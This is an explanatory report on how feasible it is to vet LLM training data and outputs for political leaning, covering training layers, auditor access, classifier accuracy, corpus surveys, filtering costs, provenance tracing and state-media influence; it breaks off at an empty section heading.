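# How feasible is it to vet the training data and outputs of large language models for political content?

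## Where political leaning can enter a model, and what vetting would have to check

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers build it by adjusting billions of numerical parameters until it predicts well which token comes next in a very large body of text, called the corpus. They then train it further to answer questions and put it inside a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Vetting a model politically means checking its training data, instructions or answers for political content or leaning, before or after release. The most obvious reason to care is that people ask chatbots about politics. Many tests also place popular models left of centre, and governments have begun to demand political neutrality from the models they buy.

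Estimates of how many people use chatbots for political information depend heavily on the wording of the poll. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey, found that in October 2026, 8% of US adults were using chatbots to find information about the midterm elections. A local news summary of the survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), adds that 40% of this group wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for. That share is based on only 427 respondents, so its margin of error is nearly six points. A larger share of adults, 15%, got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% in 2025, according to *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots Has Ticked Up* (Haner, 2026).

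Estimates of how many Americans use AI for news and politics depend on how strict the survey question is. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) cites a March 2026 poll in which 39% of Americans had used AI to understand politics "at least rarely". In a Gallup poll from May, covered in Semafor's *Americans aren't using AI for news, poll finds* (2026), 7% relied on AI for news a great deal or a fair amount. The two figures are compatible if most political use is light. Neither includes exposure that people didn't seek, such as the AI summaries that about 77% of US adults see in search results at least sometimes (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*).

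### One question, layer by layer

Suppose someone types: does rent control work? Text and instructions that shape the answer enter at several points, and different people choose them.

Pre-training is by far the largest layer. In it, the model learns to predict the next token in vast amounts of text. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The Allen Institute for AI used up to 5.9 trillion for its Olmo 3 models, whose stages Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document in *Olmo 3*. At roughly three-quarters of an English word per token, a person reading the Olmo text day and night at 250 words a minute would need more than 30,000 years. A corpus of that size will include economists' papers on rent control, landlords' blogs, tenants' union leaflets and many forum arguments. Pre-training on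 these texts shifts the probability of each possible next token given the tokens before it, rather than storing a verdict on them. After "most economists think rent control", for example, some continuations become more likely than others.

A developer influences the balance of opinion in the training data mostly by selecting documents. The Olmo team started from a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens, drew a mix of about 6 trillion from it, and repeated documents that scored well for quality. A quality score that favours academic prose over forum posts would change the balance of opinion on rent control, even if nobody had written a political rule. Two shorter stages follow. The first, called "mid-training", uses 100 billion tokens chosen to improve code, mathematics and question answering. The second uses 50 or 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text the model can handle.

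Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into a chat model, usually by training it first on example answers, then on judgements of which of two answers is better, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. During post-training, someone has to choose, or use another model to choose, whether a good answer on rent control opens with findings about housing supply or with the tenants who kept their homes. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that post-training for the Olmo 3 family used 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the amount used in pre-training.

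Even a small amount of post-training data can be hard to vet. DeepSeek first trains separate specialist models for domains such as mathematics and instruction following, and then trains a single model to match their output. The specialists' behaviour therefore partly shapes the final model, so a vetter who asked for the post-training data would have to examine the specialists too.

After release, a deployer (a company or agency that offers the model to its own users) can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. A property portal might use a few thousand of its own customer-service replies. The deployer can also leave the parameters unchanged and write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation and that can run from one line to many pages. An instruction such as "on contested policies, give the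 main arguments of each side" can change the rent-control answer immediately, without any training. Developers also write system prompts for their own chatbots, and Metaxa and Engler note that developers do not consistently disclose changes to them.

If the chatbot has a search tool, it also fetches a few web pages and adds them to the question. The same question may draw on a think tank's report one day and a city council's the next. Memory features add stored facts about the user, such as an occupation or a town, so a landlord and a tenant may get different replies. Finally, separate programs called filters or guardrails, such as Llama Guard, screen questions and answers and can block either.

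### Who can read which layer

Researchers classify access to a model as white-box, grey-box or black-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a paper on investigations after an AI system has done harm, defines white-box access as having the model's weights, its training data and the pipeline behind them. Grey-box access covers logs, system prompts and stores of retrieved documents, but not the base model's weights or training data. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. For a closed model, whose developer does not release the weights, the position is roughly as follows, using the training sizes of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Olmo 3 as stand-ins.

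| Layer | Rough size | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | 6 to 33 trillion tokens | The developer |
| Post-training examples and judgements | Tens of billions of tokens | The developer |
| Later fine-tuning data | Often thousands of examples | Whoever supplied them, and the developer if it hosts the training |
| System prompt | A line to many pages | Its author; outsiders only if the author publishes it or it leaks |
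| Retrieved pages | A handful per question | The operator of the service; users, where the answer cites its pages |
| Filters | One or more separate programs | The operator |
| The answer | Often a few hundred words | Everyone |

Regulators are missing from the table because published accounts differ on how much access they have. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat an outside regulator as the typical black-box investigator. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) say regulators have grey-box or white-box access, while outside researchers and users have black-box access. The difference is probably due to legal powers, since some agencies can order a company to hand over its logs and others have to ask.

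In practice, evaluators from outside a company get less access than either scheme suggests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that they "rarely — if ever" receive training data and often can only query the model, at the developer's discretion. It also lists training data separately from white-box access to the weights. That is the more useful distinction for political vetting, because many developers release weights without data.

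DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters, run them under any system prompt, fine-tune them, study the internal activations, and keep a copy that will not change between tests. This access does not include the 33 trillion tokens of training data. The developer of a fully open model, such as Olmo 3, publishes the training data too.

Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pre-training. Of the 27 open-weight releases, one met the criterion for naming public datasets, and none met the criterion for reporting which domains make up the corpus. All 14 fully open releases gave enough information to replicate the data, but only three met the criterion on domains. Even with a fully open model, then, anyone who wants to know how much political content the corpus contains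 will usually have to measure it. Disclosure also does not reliably carry over from one version to the next. Meta's report on the first Llama model named the data sources and the proportion taken from each, but its later Llama reports contain no equivalent breakdown.

Fully open models also tend to be much smaller. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, and a more recent fully open model, described in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), has 16 billion, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. What researchers learn about data from small models may not hold for large ones.

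Most of the leading models, including Claude, GPT and Gemini, are closed, and outsiders can test little more than their answers. Vadlamani and colleagues attribute the secrecy to competition, and Brundage and colleagues accept that some of the details are legitimately confidential. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) gave 13 companies an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, with training data among the most opaque subjects. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index's criteria and list of companies, but some companies did stop disclosing information they had previously disclosed.

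### What counts as political

Complaints that a chatbot is "political" conflate political content, stance and leaning. Political content is any text about politics, including a neutral encyclopaedia entry on New York's rent rules. A stance is support for or opposition to one policy or claim, as in "rent control does more harm than good". A leaning is a consistent tilt across many issues, usually placed on a left-right scale. One stance does not establish a leaning, because a model that argues against rent control may also argue for higher inheritance taxes.

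Factual error is also distinct from political leaning, since a wrong election date can mislead supporters of any party. *voters are using ai to fact check*, from the newsletter anchorchange, describes a test in which the British think tank Demos asked AI services about three Scottish constituencies. The services gave misinformation in response to 34% of the questions, including wrong election dates and a false claim that voters needed identification at polling stations.

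Censorship shows up as refusal or omission. Metaxa and Engler cite refusal rates averaging around 33% for Chinese models such as DeepSeek on topics politically sensitive in China. A test that scores only the stances in a model's answers will miss this censorship.

Factual accuracy and political leaning are hard to separate. An answer on rent control can contain only true sentences and still favour one side by mentioning certain studies first. Metaxa and Engler also cite research in which optimising models for truthfulness produced a left-leaning tilt, so a developer who removes errors may increase a model's measured leaning.

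### Precision and recall

Nobody can read trillions of tokens, so vetting at that scale requires automatic classifiers. Precision and recall measure how well a classifier works. Suppose 50 of 1,000 documents are political, and the classifier flags 60 documents, of which 40 are political. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that are political, is 40/60, or 67%. Its recall, the share of political documents that it flags, is 40/50, or 80%.

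Precision and recall both matter, and precision depends on the material as well as on the classifier. If the same classifier, with unchanged error rates, runs on 1,000 documents of which only 5 are political, it will find 4 of them and wrongly flag about 21 others. Recall is still 80%, but precision drops to 16%, so most of the documents a human checker reviews are false alarms. In a corpus of a billion documents, 5% of them political, a recall of 80% leaves ten million political documents unflagged. Someone can correct for these misses when making a rough estimate of how much political content a corpus contains, but not when looking for a few planted documents.

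### Four tests of feasibility

"Feasible" is too vague to test, but it can be split into four questions. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

1. Can the checker see the material? A deployer can read its own system prompt in minutes. For the leading closed models, almost nobody outside the developer can read the corpus.

2. Can anyone classify it reliably? This is partly a matter of precision and recall, but both presuppose human labels to measure against, and the people who write the labels have to agree. Is a paper finding that rent control shrinks the supply of flats right-wing, or is it just economics? If trained readers split on that, no classifier can settle it.

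3. Does its content predict the model's behaviour? Every later layer can strengthen, cancel or reverse what an earlier one put in. If the link between corpus and answers is weak, even a perfect survey of the corpus will tell a buyer little about what the chatbot says on rent control.

4. Can anyone verify a correction? Say a developer announces that it has removed a tilt. A checker would want to put the same questions to the model before and after, many times over, because the answers vary at random, and would need the model to hold still in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues list the ways in which it does not: developers update models in the middle of an evaluation, or swap in weaker ones without notice when their servers are overloaded. Metaxa and Engler run a monitoring system, AI Watchman, that repeats the same queries on hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025, while the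 Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, it registered a rise in GPT-5's refusals on prompts about abortion. They cannot prove why. A week later the rate was back to normal, and an audit that began then would have found nothing.

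## Surveys of the political content in open training data

Anyone can sample the training data of fully open models and count what is in it. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough count so far in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They have since revised the study to focus on newer models, which changed many of the figures.

The latest revision covers six datasets. Four are for pre-training: Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3, used in the first two stages of training Olmo 3; RefinedWeb, used to train Falcon2-11B; and the Pile, used to train Pythia-12B. The other two are from Olmo 3's post-training. SFT3 contains example conversations, and DPO3 contains pairs of answers with one marked as preferred. The researchers chose model families whose corpora do not overlap, so shared files can't explain any similarity between the corpora.

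The team chose its documents by reservoir sampling, which draws a uniform random sample from a stream of unknown length. The algorithm keeps the first N documents, then adds the i-th document with probability N/i, replacing one of the current N at random. In an earlier version of the survey, based on Olmo 2, a sample of 100,000 documents from the main corpus was 4.1% left-leaning and 1.5% right-leaning, and a sample of 200,000 was 4.3% and 1.6%. With 200,000 documents, the margin of error for a share of 1.5% is about 0.05 percentage points. Sampling error is therefore negligible for broad shares, but a sample of this size would almost certainly miss a few hundred planted documents among billions. The sample also gives a two-line comment the same weight as a long report, whereas in training a document's weight depends on how many tokens it has.

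Two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, then labeled each sampled document as left, neutral or right by outputting a single digit. If one label was neutral and the other was left or right, the team kept the left or right label. If one label was left and the other right, the team used Gemma's label.

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six datasets. The ratio of left to right ranged from 1.66 to 2.55 in the pre-training corpora, and was 4.47 in DPO3 and 6.29 in SFT3. Left- and right-leaning documents together made up about 5.4% of the pre-training data on average and 2.5% of the post-training data. Dolma 3 has 3.87 billion documents, so 5.4% of it would be about 200 million.

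The 5.4% covers only text with a political leaning. A plain report of an election result counts as neutral, as do recipes and computer code. When the team sorted 30,000 neutral documents by topic, the largest clusters were casual conversation and programming exercises, but 658 documents (about 2%) fell into a cluster about government and elections.

Some of the skew in SFT3 may have little to do with party politics. One of the main topics among its politically leaning documents has keywords such as "stereotypes", "inclusive", "diversity" and "harmful". This topic probably consists of example replies in which a chatbot declines to generalise about a group.

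Left-leaning and right-leaning text also come from different sources. In the Olmo 2 version, the biggest sources of left-leaning text were The Guardian and HuffPost. Right-leaning text came more often from blogs and online communities such as FreeRepublic. In the more heavily filtered mid-training data, the prominent right-leaning sites included Conservapedia and the Institute for Creation Research. Quality filters could therefore shift the political balance, though Ceron and colleagues found that differences in curation mostly did not change the direction of the skew.

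### How good are the labels?

To test the classifier, the team started with 4,434 articles from 94 heavily visited US news outlets. Two annotators with postgraduate degrees had rated each article on a seven-point scale from very left to very right, and an undergraduate had settled their disagreements. The team then removed some of the neutral articles to balance the classes, which left 2,923. Qwen3.5-27B scored as follows on these articles.

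| Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Neutral | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Right | 0.81 | 0.73 |

Gemma4-31B did about the same. Each model missed half of the left-leaning articles but only about three in ten of the right-leaning ones, mostly by labeling them neutral. Combining the two models should catch more of both, but also produce more false alarms.

The classifier's unequal recall distorts the measured ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents. If a sample of 100,000 web documents has 3,000 that lean left, 2,000 that lean right and 95,000 that are neutral, the true ratio is 1.5. With Qwen's recall, the classifier would find 1,518 of the left-leaning documents and 1,454 of the right-leaning ones, so the sample would look balanced. Multiplying the measured ratio by 0.727/0.506, or 1.44, corrects this error. The correction would raise a measured ratio of 1.66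 to 2.4 and one of 2.55 to 3.7. If unequal recall were the only error, the survey would understate the surplus of left-leaning text. Ceron and colleagues suspect an error in the same direction.

False alarms can bias the measured left-to-right ratio in either direction, and they matter more on the web than in the news test because neutral documents are much more common there. Qwen wrongly gave a leaning to about 10% of neutral news articles. If it did so for only 1% of neutral web pages, it would still add 950 false alarms to the 2,972 correct finds in the example. Ignoring confusion between left and right, precision would drop from 90% in the news test to 76%. The measured ratio would be 1.7 if all the false alarms were labeled left, but 0.63 if they were all labeled right, and the corpus would then appear right-leaning.

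The Olmo 2 version used a Llama model as its classifier, which labelled 14.1% of neutral news articles as left and 5.5% as right. That ratio of 2.6 is close to the 2.3 to 3.1 that the survey then found in the pre-training corpora, so classifier error could explain some of the imbalance. The newer classifiers look better on this point. Qwen's precision and recall imply that it wrongly labelled about 93 articles as left and 105 as right. But nobody has measured how often neutral web pages are mislabelled. The team built a second test from web documents, but it includes only those that clearly leaned one way on the policies they discussed, so it can't measure this error.

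The wording of the prompt also matters a lot. Llama-3.3-70B's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.51 to 0.72 on the news articles across 14 prompts. The team's final prompt defines left as a clear bias toward Democratic or progressive views and right as a bias toward Republican or conservative ones, so the model classifies even Indian and Scottish articles by American party politics. The prompt lists "death tax" as a right-leaning term and "estate tax" as a left-leaning one, although "estate tax" is the legal name.

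The team also ran a check without a classifier, counting documents by the outlet that published them. Pages from left-leaning outlets made up 1.09% of Dolma 3, and pages from right-leaning outlets 0.20%. RefinedWeb and Dolmino 3 showed a similar gap. These counts are good evidence for the direction of the skew but weaker evidence for its size, since the implied left-to-right ratios of 5 or 6 are more than double the classifier's. The outlet list is also lopsided, with 74 of the 94 outlets counted as left-leaning because annotators marked more of their articles left than right.

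For a separate part of the study, two people read 200 web documents on each of eight policy issues and marked whether each document supported the policy, opposed it or did neither. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.48 to 0.89 depending on the issue. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and equals (observed − expected)/(1 − expected). When most documents are neutral, kappa can be low even if the readers usually agree. On one issue, 174 of the 200 final labels were neutral. Two readers who each used the labels in those proportions would agree 77% of the time by chance, so 88% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.49. A low kappa here means that the readers often disagreed about the few documents that at least one of them marked as taking a side.

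Qwen3.6-27B, the model that labelled stances, matched these human labels reasonably well. Its precision averaged 0.77 and its recall 0.88, with its lowest precision, 0.69, on law and order. The scores for single issues are not very reliable, because one issue had only 26 documents with any stance and another had only 8 on the opposing side.

### A correlation over eight issues

Ceron and colleagues used the eight issues to compare data with behaviour. For each issue, they scored how far the leaning documents in a corpus supported or opposed the policy, then scored the answers of the model trained on that corpus. The correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.88 over seven pairs of model and dataset, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The highest correlation was 0.96, for SFT3 and the version of Olmo 3 trained on it. The lowest, 0.66 for Pythia and the Pile,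 was not statistically significant, and Pythia often failed to give a valid answer.

With only eight data points, the correlations are imprecise. For Falcon and RefinedWeb, the correlation of 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98, which ranges from a moderate link to a near-perfect one. Most of the correlations barely changed when the team left out each issue in turn, so no single issue is responsible for them.

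A bigger difficulty is that the wording of the issues inflates the correlation. Support is the left-leaning answer on four of them (open foreign policy, environmental protection, the welfare state and a liberal society) and the right-leaning answer on the other four (liberal economic policy, law and order, restrictive migration and restrictive financial policy). A corpus and a model that both lean left overall will score high on the first four and low on the others, which is enough to produce a high correlation. If the strengths of the stances were spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.6, and the strength of the corpus's stance on an issue were unrelated to the strength of the model's, the correlation would still be about 0.94. A figure of 0.88 therefore shows that data and model lean the same way, but it is little evidence of whether the data predict the model's position on each issue. Law and order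 is one sign that they might, because both the documents and most of the models had only a weak stance on it.

The correlation also can't show that a model got its political tilt from its own corpus. The four pre-training corpora are so similar (their stances correlate at 0.96 on average) that any of them would have matched. Falcon correlates at 0.88 with RefinedWeb, its own corpus, and RefinedWeb correlates at 0.956 with Dolma 3. Those two figures imply that Falcon's correlation with Dolma 3, which it was not trained on, is between 0.70 and 0.98. Ceron and colleagues say that their result is an association and does not establish that changing the data would change the model.

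The comparison suggests that Olmo 3's political lean arose before post-training, since the base model already leaned in the same direction as the post-trained versions. The post-training datasets SFT3 and DPO3 had significantly stronger stances than the pooled pre-training data on five and three of the eight issues, respectively, yet the correlation between data and model rose only slightly from stage to stage. This evidence comes from a single model family, because Olmo 3 is the only one in the study with data for every stage.

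### What it costs to label a whole corpus

Surveying a sample of 200,000 documents from a corpus costs roughly $100. Ceron and colleagues needed about a day on one GPU, the type of processor used for AI, for every 100,000 documents, and Ettinger and colleagues assume a price of $2 per GPU-hour when they estimate the cost of Olmo 3. Labelling every document in a corpus, which is necessary for removing or reweighting political text, would cost much more.

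The arithmetic is simple. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token that it reads. In training it performs about six, because it must also work out how to adjust each parameter. With a classifier of C parameters, a model of M parameters and a corpus of D tokens:

labelling ÷ training = (2 × C × D) ÷ (6 × M × D) = C ÷ 3M

The ratio of labelling compute to training compute doesn't depend on the size of the corpus. A 31-billion-parameter classifier such as Gemma4-31B, reading the corpus of a 7-billion-parameter model, uses 31/21, or about one and a half times, as much compute as training the model. Running Qwen3.5-27B as well brings the total to nearly three times. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the single classifier uses about a third of the training compute, and for a model with a trillion parameters about 1%. Many of the largest models use only some of their parameters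 for each token, and only those active parameters count in this comparison. Even so, thorough labelling takes the least compute relative to training for the richest developers and is hardest for the small open projects whose data outsiders can see.

Smaller classifiers make it more practical to label large datasets. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained to label documents for 18 properties, including educational value and commercial bias. It needs about 10 GPU-hours per million documents. On 3,936 GPUs, it labelled roughly 500 million documents in about three and a half hours. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a half-billion-parameter model trained to imitate one 64 times its size. It labelled 23.6 billion documents by subject, type and quality in about 90,000 GPU-hours, and its agreement with other annotators was within 3% of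 the larger model's.

At those speeds, labelling the 3.87 billion documents of Dolma 3 would take the following shares of the roughly 40,700 GPU-days used for the main pre-training run of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model. The shares are rough because the GPUs differ in type.

| Labelling at the speed of | GPU-days | Share of the training run |
|---|---|---|
| Ceron and colleagues | 38,700 | 95% |
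| Idahl and colleagues (4 billion parameters) | 1,660 | 4% |
| *Essential-Web v1.0* (0.5 billion parameters) | 615 | 1.5% |

The formula predicts the 4% figure almost exactly but gives far less than 95% for the large classifiers, probably because a research script on one GPU wastes capacity that a tuned cluster would use.

Reading only the start of each document saves more. Web pages in the Olmo pool average about 840 tokens, so stopping after 512 cuts the reading by at least 40%. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) tested a 73-million-parameter classifier that works from a numerical summary of the first 512 tokens. It was 7.5% less accurate overall than a model that generates its labels. The loss was about 2% for timeliness, which tends to show in the opening paragraphs, but 17% for a detailed classification of document type.

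None of these small classifiers labels political leaning, which may be harder. Ceron and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT, a much smaller type of model, to sort the news articles. Its larger version scored 0.59, while the big models scored 0.70 or more with a good prompt. A classifier that stops at 512 tokens would also mislabel an opinion piece that sets out the other side's case first and turns against it halfway through. Someone could probably train a small model to copy a large one's political labels at a few per cent of the training cost, but it would also copy the large model's blind spots.

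### Filtering in practice

Developers already sort whole corpora by subject. The Olmo 3 team used a lightweight classifier to assign each of 9.7 billion web documents to one of 24 topics, including politics. They then split each topic into 20 quality levels, giving 480 bins whose shares of the final mix they could set separately. To choose the shares, they trained many tiny models on different mixes and compared their test scores. The chosen mix gave far more weight to science and software. The process didn't target politics, but it changed the amount of political text in the corpus. Labeling documents by political leaning as well would be a modest extension of this method.

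The best evidence that filtering can also change a model comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which describes an attempt to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The researchers first searched the pre-training documents for 6,178 technical terms, then ran a ModernBERT classifier on any document that contained at least two of them. Only about 8% of the documents went to the classifier, so the whole procedure, including building the classifier, added 0.83% to the compute used for training. In tests, the word list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were relevant, so the classifier was used to remove the false positives.

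Filtering lowered the model's average score on two tests of hazardous biology from about 40% to 30%, while its general knowledge stayed roughly the same. The filtered models also resisted as many as 10,000 steps of further training on the kind of material that had been filtered out. They could still use such material when someone put it in the prompt.

The keyword-based first pass would work less well for politics, because a word like "tax" doesn't show that a document is political the way "phlebovirus" shows that one is about virology. Searching only the documents categorized as politics would also miss some, since the Ceron survey found politically leaning documents about farming, films and Christianity too.

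Filtering may be poorly suited to removing a political leaning. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that it works well for precise facts, which only a small set of documents can teach, and much less well for general tendencies. In earlier experiments that they discuss, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to talk into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues did not test political leaning, but it seems much more like a general tendency than a precise fact. It can arise from millions of documents, many of which no classifier would flag.

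Filtering also removes knowledge along with opinion. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing single tokens works better than removing whole documents and that the labels need not be perfect. Its classifier still selects text related to a subject, which is a broader category than text that teaches the unwanted skill. A filter against partisan writing on rent control would have the same fault and would delete much of what the model might have learned about rents.

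### Tracing an answer back to its sources

A checker can start from a suspicious answer and look for its origins in the training data, instead of labelling the corpus. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built OLMoTrace, a public tool that does this for Olmo models, searching 4.6 trillion tokens in about four and a half seconds.

The system is fast because it uses a prebuilt index of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. From each position in the answer, the system looks for the longest run of words that also appears verbatim in the training data. It keeps the most distinctive runs, those with many or rare tokens, up to about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. For each run, it fetches up to ten documents and ranks them by how much vocabulary they share with the whole exchange.

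This is useful for a claimed fact or a slogan. If a chatbot's answer on rent control contains a striking sentence from a campaign leaflet, the checker will see the leaflet. But Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not mean the document caused the answer. The page might be quoting the sentence to attack it. The ten documents may also be a random sample from thousands.

*OLMoTrace* also depends on exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) used it as a baseline when testing whether such systems could find the source of code after its variables were renamed. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did, because every new name broke the match. People paraphrase political arguments far more than they do code, and a model can argue against rent control for a page without repeating ten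 consecutive words from any source.

Influence functions address causation directly by estimating how much the probability of an answer would change if one training document had counted slightly more. The estimate multiplies three things: the direction in which the document pushes the model's parameters, the direction that would make the answer more likely, and a correction for how the parameters interact. That correction involves a table with a row and a column for every parameter, or 49 quintillion entries for a model with 7 billion parameters, so researchers have to approximate it. They must also repeat the calculation for each document, and Liu and colleagues consider the method intractable for trillions of tokens. Even a perfect version would explain only one answer at a time, while a political leaning shows up over many answers and may come from the tiny effects of a very large number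 of documents.

### Closed corpora, and which balance to aim for

All of these methods need the training data. The developer of a closed model could run any of them in-house, and Liu and colleagues note that their system works for any company with access to its full corpus. Outsiders have only indirect evidence. They can give the model the first half of a distinctive sentence, such as a party slogan or a line from the Chinese state media that researchers have found in open web data, and check whether it completes the sentence word for word. If it does, the text was probably in the corpus, most likely in many copies. A failure shows little, because models memorise only a small part of their training data. The test also doesn't measure proportions, since a model that can reproduce both parties' manifestos may have been trained on one of them a hundred times as often.

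Anyone who finds a political imbalance in open training data still has to decide what the balance should be. The obvious target is equal numbers of left- and right-leaning documents. With 2.5 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, a developer could discard 60% of the left-leaning documents, which would remove a good deal of ordinary newspaper reporting, or include each right-leaning document two and a half times on average, which would add text from the blogs and religious sites that supply so much of that side. Another possible target is the balance of the electorate, but the developer would have to choose a country, because what counts as left-leaning varies. The American definitions in the classifier's prompt count support for public healthcare as left-leaning, while in Britain the Conservative Party also supports the National Health Service. A corpus with equal numbers of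 documents can still have more tokens from one side or be unbalanced on single issues.

Ceron and colleagues ask developers to document what a corpus contains so that others can trace a model's behaviour to it. They do not ask for equal balance, since they think real neutrality is impossible and that giving every opinion the same space would mean including defences of Nazism. Documentation is a more modest demand and takes far less work, because a sample of the corpus is enough. A developer who also wants to correct the balance needs to know how much a model's answers change when the data change, which can't be learned from counting documents.

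## Tracing political leaning from data to model

Vetting training data for political content is easier when the vetter knows which data influence a chatbot's leaning. If the leaning comes from post-training rather than pre-training, the text worth checking may be a hundredth of the size, and the developer chose much of it deliberately.

For years, researchers usually attributed a model's political leaning to pre-training. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, measured the leanings of pre-trained models on a social and an economic axis, and concluded that these leanings reinforce the polarisation in the corpora. They also found that the biases carried over into hate-speech and misinformation detectors built on such models. The 0.88 correlation between data and models that Ceron and colleagues reported fits this account.

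Two papers from May 2026 attribute political leaning in language models to different sources. Waight, Yang and colleagues trace pro-government answers to state media in the training corpus (*State media control influences large language models*, Nature). Bladon and Bent trace national favouritism to post-training (*It's the Humans, Not the Data*).

### State media in the corpus

Waight and colleagues ran six studies, five of them on China, where researchers can trace state control of the press. The Communist Party's Publicity Department sends scripts to newspapers, which print them as ordinary articles. The team had 530,694 articles that earlier research had identified as scripted, plus 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They call both sets "state-coordinated media".

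In the first study, they searched for this text in CulturaX, an open corpus of cleaned web pages with about 189 million documents in Chinese. They scored the similarity of documents' five-word sequences from 0 (no shared sequences) to 1 (the same sequences in the same proportions) and counted 0.2 or more as a match. Two research assistants checked pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

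About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, 12 times as many as matched Chinese Wikipedia in the same kind of search. The match rate was higher among documents that mention Chinese leaders or political institutions, ranging from 3% to 24% depending on the keyword, while documents about football or the weather stayed close to the overall rate.

Blocking the websites of the Chinese government and press would keep out little of this material, because only 12.2% of the matched documents came from a known government or news domain. Some of the ten domains with the most matches belong to a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a fiction-reading site. Most matched pages share only some passages with an article rather than reprinting it, because official phrasing has spread across the Chinese internet.

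The government domains and 3,383 mainland news sites on the team's list supply 7.64% of the Chinese documents. By a rough estimate, blocking them would delete about 14 million documents to remove some 380,000 matches, a recall of 12% and a precision of under 3%. That is only 1.6 times as many matches as deleting the same number of documents at random would remove. A more complete list would do better, since the team probably missed some official sites. Searching for the text itself would do much better, but a developer would need copies of the scripts. No filter can restore the criticism that censors removed before anyone crawled the web.

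CulturaX is open, but the corpora behind commercial models are not, so the second study tested what the models had memorised. It used 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. The study gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first half of each phrase. The models came close to the original ending for between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, a share at least as high as for the other phrases.

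To check whether official slogans are so formulaic that a model could predict their endings without having trained on them, the team counted how many different ways each opening continues in CulturaX. Only 6% of the state-coordinated openings had a single continuation, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones, so the slogans were if anything harder to predict. The result is good evidence that commercial models trained on this material, but not of how much of it they trained on, because the team deliberately chose phrases that recur often.

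### Adding scripted news to a model

Only in the third study did the team change the training data. They took Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, in its 13-billion-parameter version, which had seen very little Chinese. They continued its pre-training on one of three sets of text:

- scripted news articles
- other state-controlled news, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length
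- ordinary Chinese web pages, matched by length

They then post-trained every version on the same 6,706 instructions with answers, mostly in English, and asked each one 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a Llama 2 without the extra pre-training. If the extra text had no effect, the new version's answers should be judged more favourable about half the time.

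After training on 6,400 scripted examples (at most 3.3 million tokens), the model gave the more favourable answer in Chinese almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also raised the rate, but by less, so part of the effect comes from training on Chinese text of any kind. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted examples, it answered that China is a democratic country. The effect was strongest in Chinese and weaker in Japanese and Korean, whose writing shares some tokens with Chinese. English answers also shifted, but less.

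The 80% measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. Waight and colleagues also added the scripted articles at the very end of Llama 2's pre-training, when new text tends to have more influence than it would have had earlier. They acknowledge this, and describe the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism rather than imitating commercial training. To save computing power, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The main result held when they repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1. But the effect shrank when they translated the post-training examples into Chinese, which suggests that post-training in the right language can undo some of the corpus's influence.

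### Chinese answers and English answers

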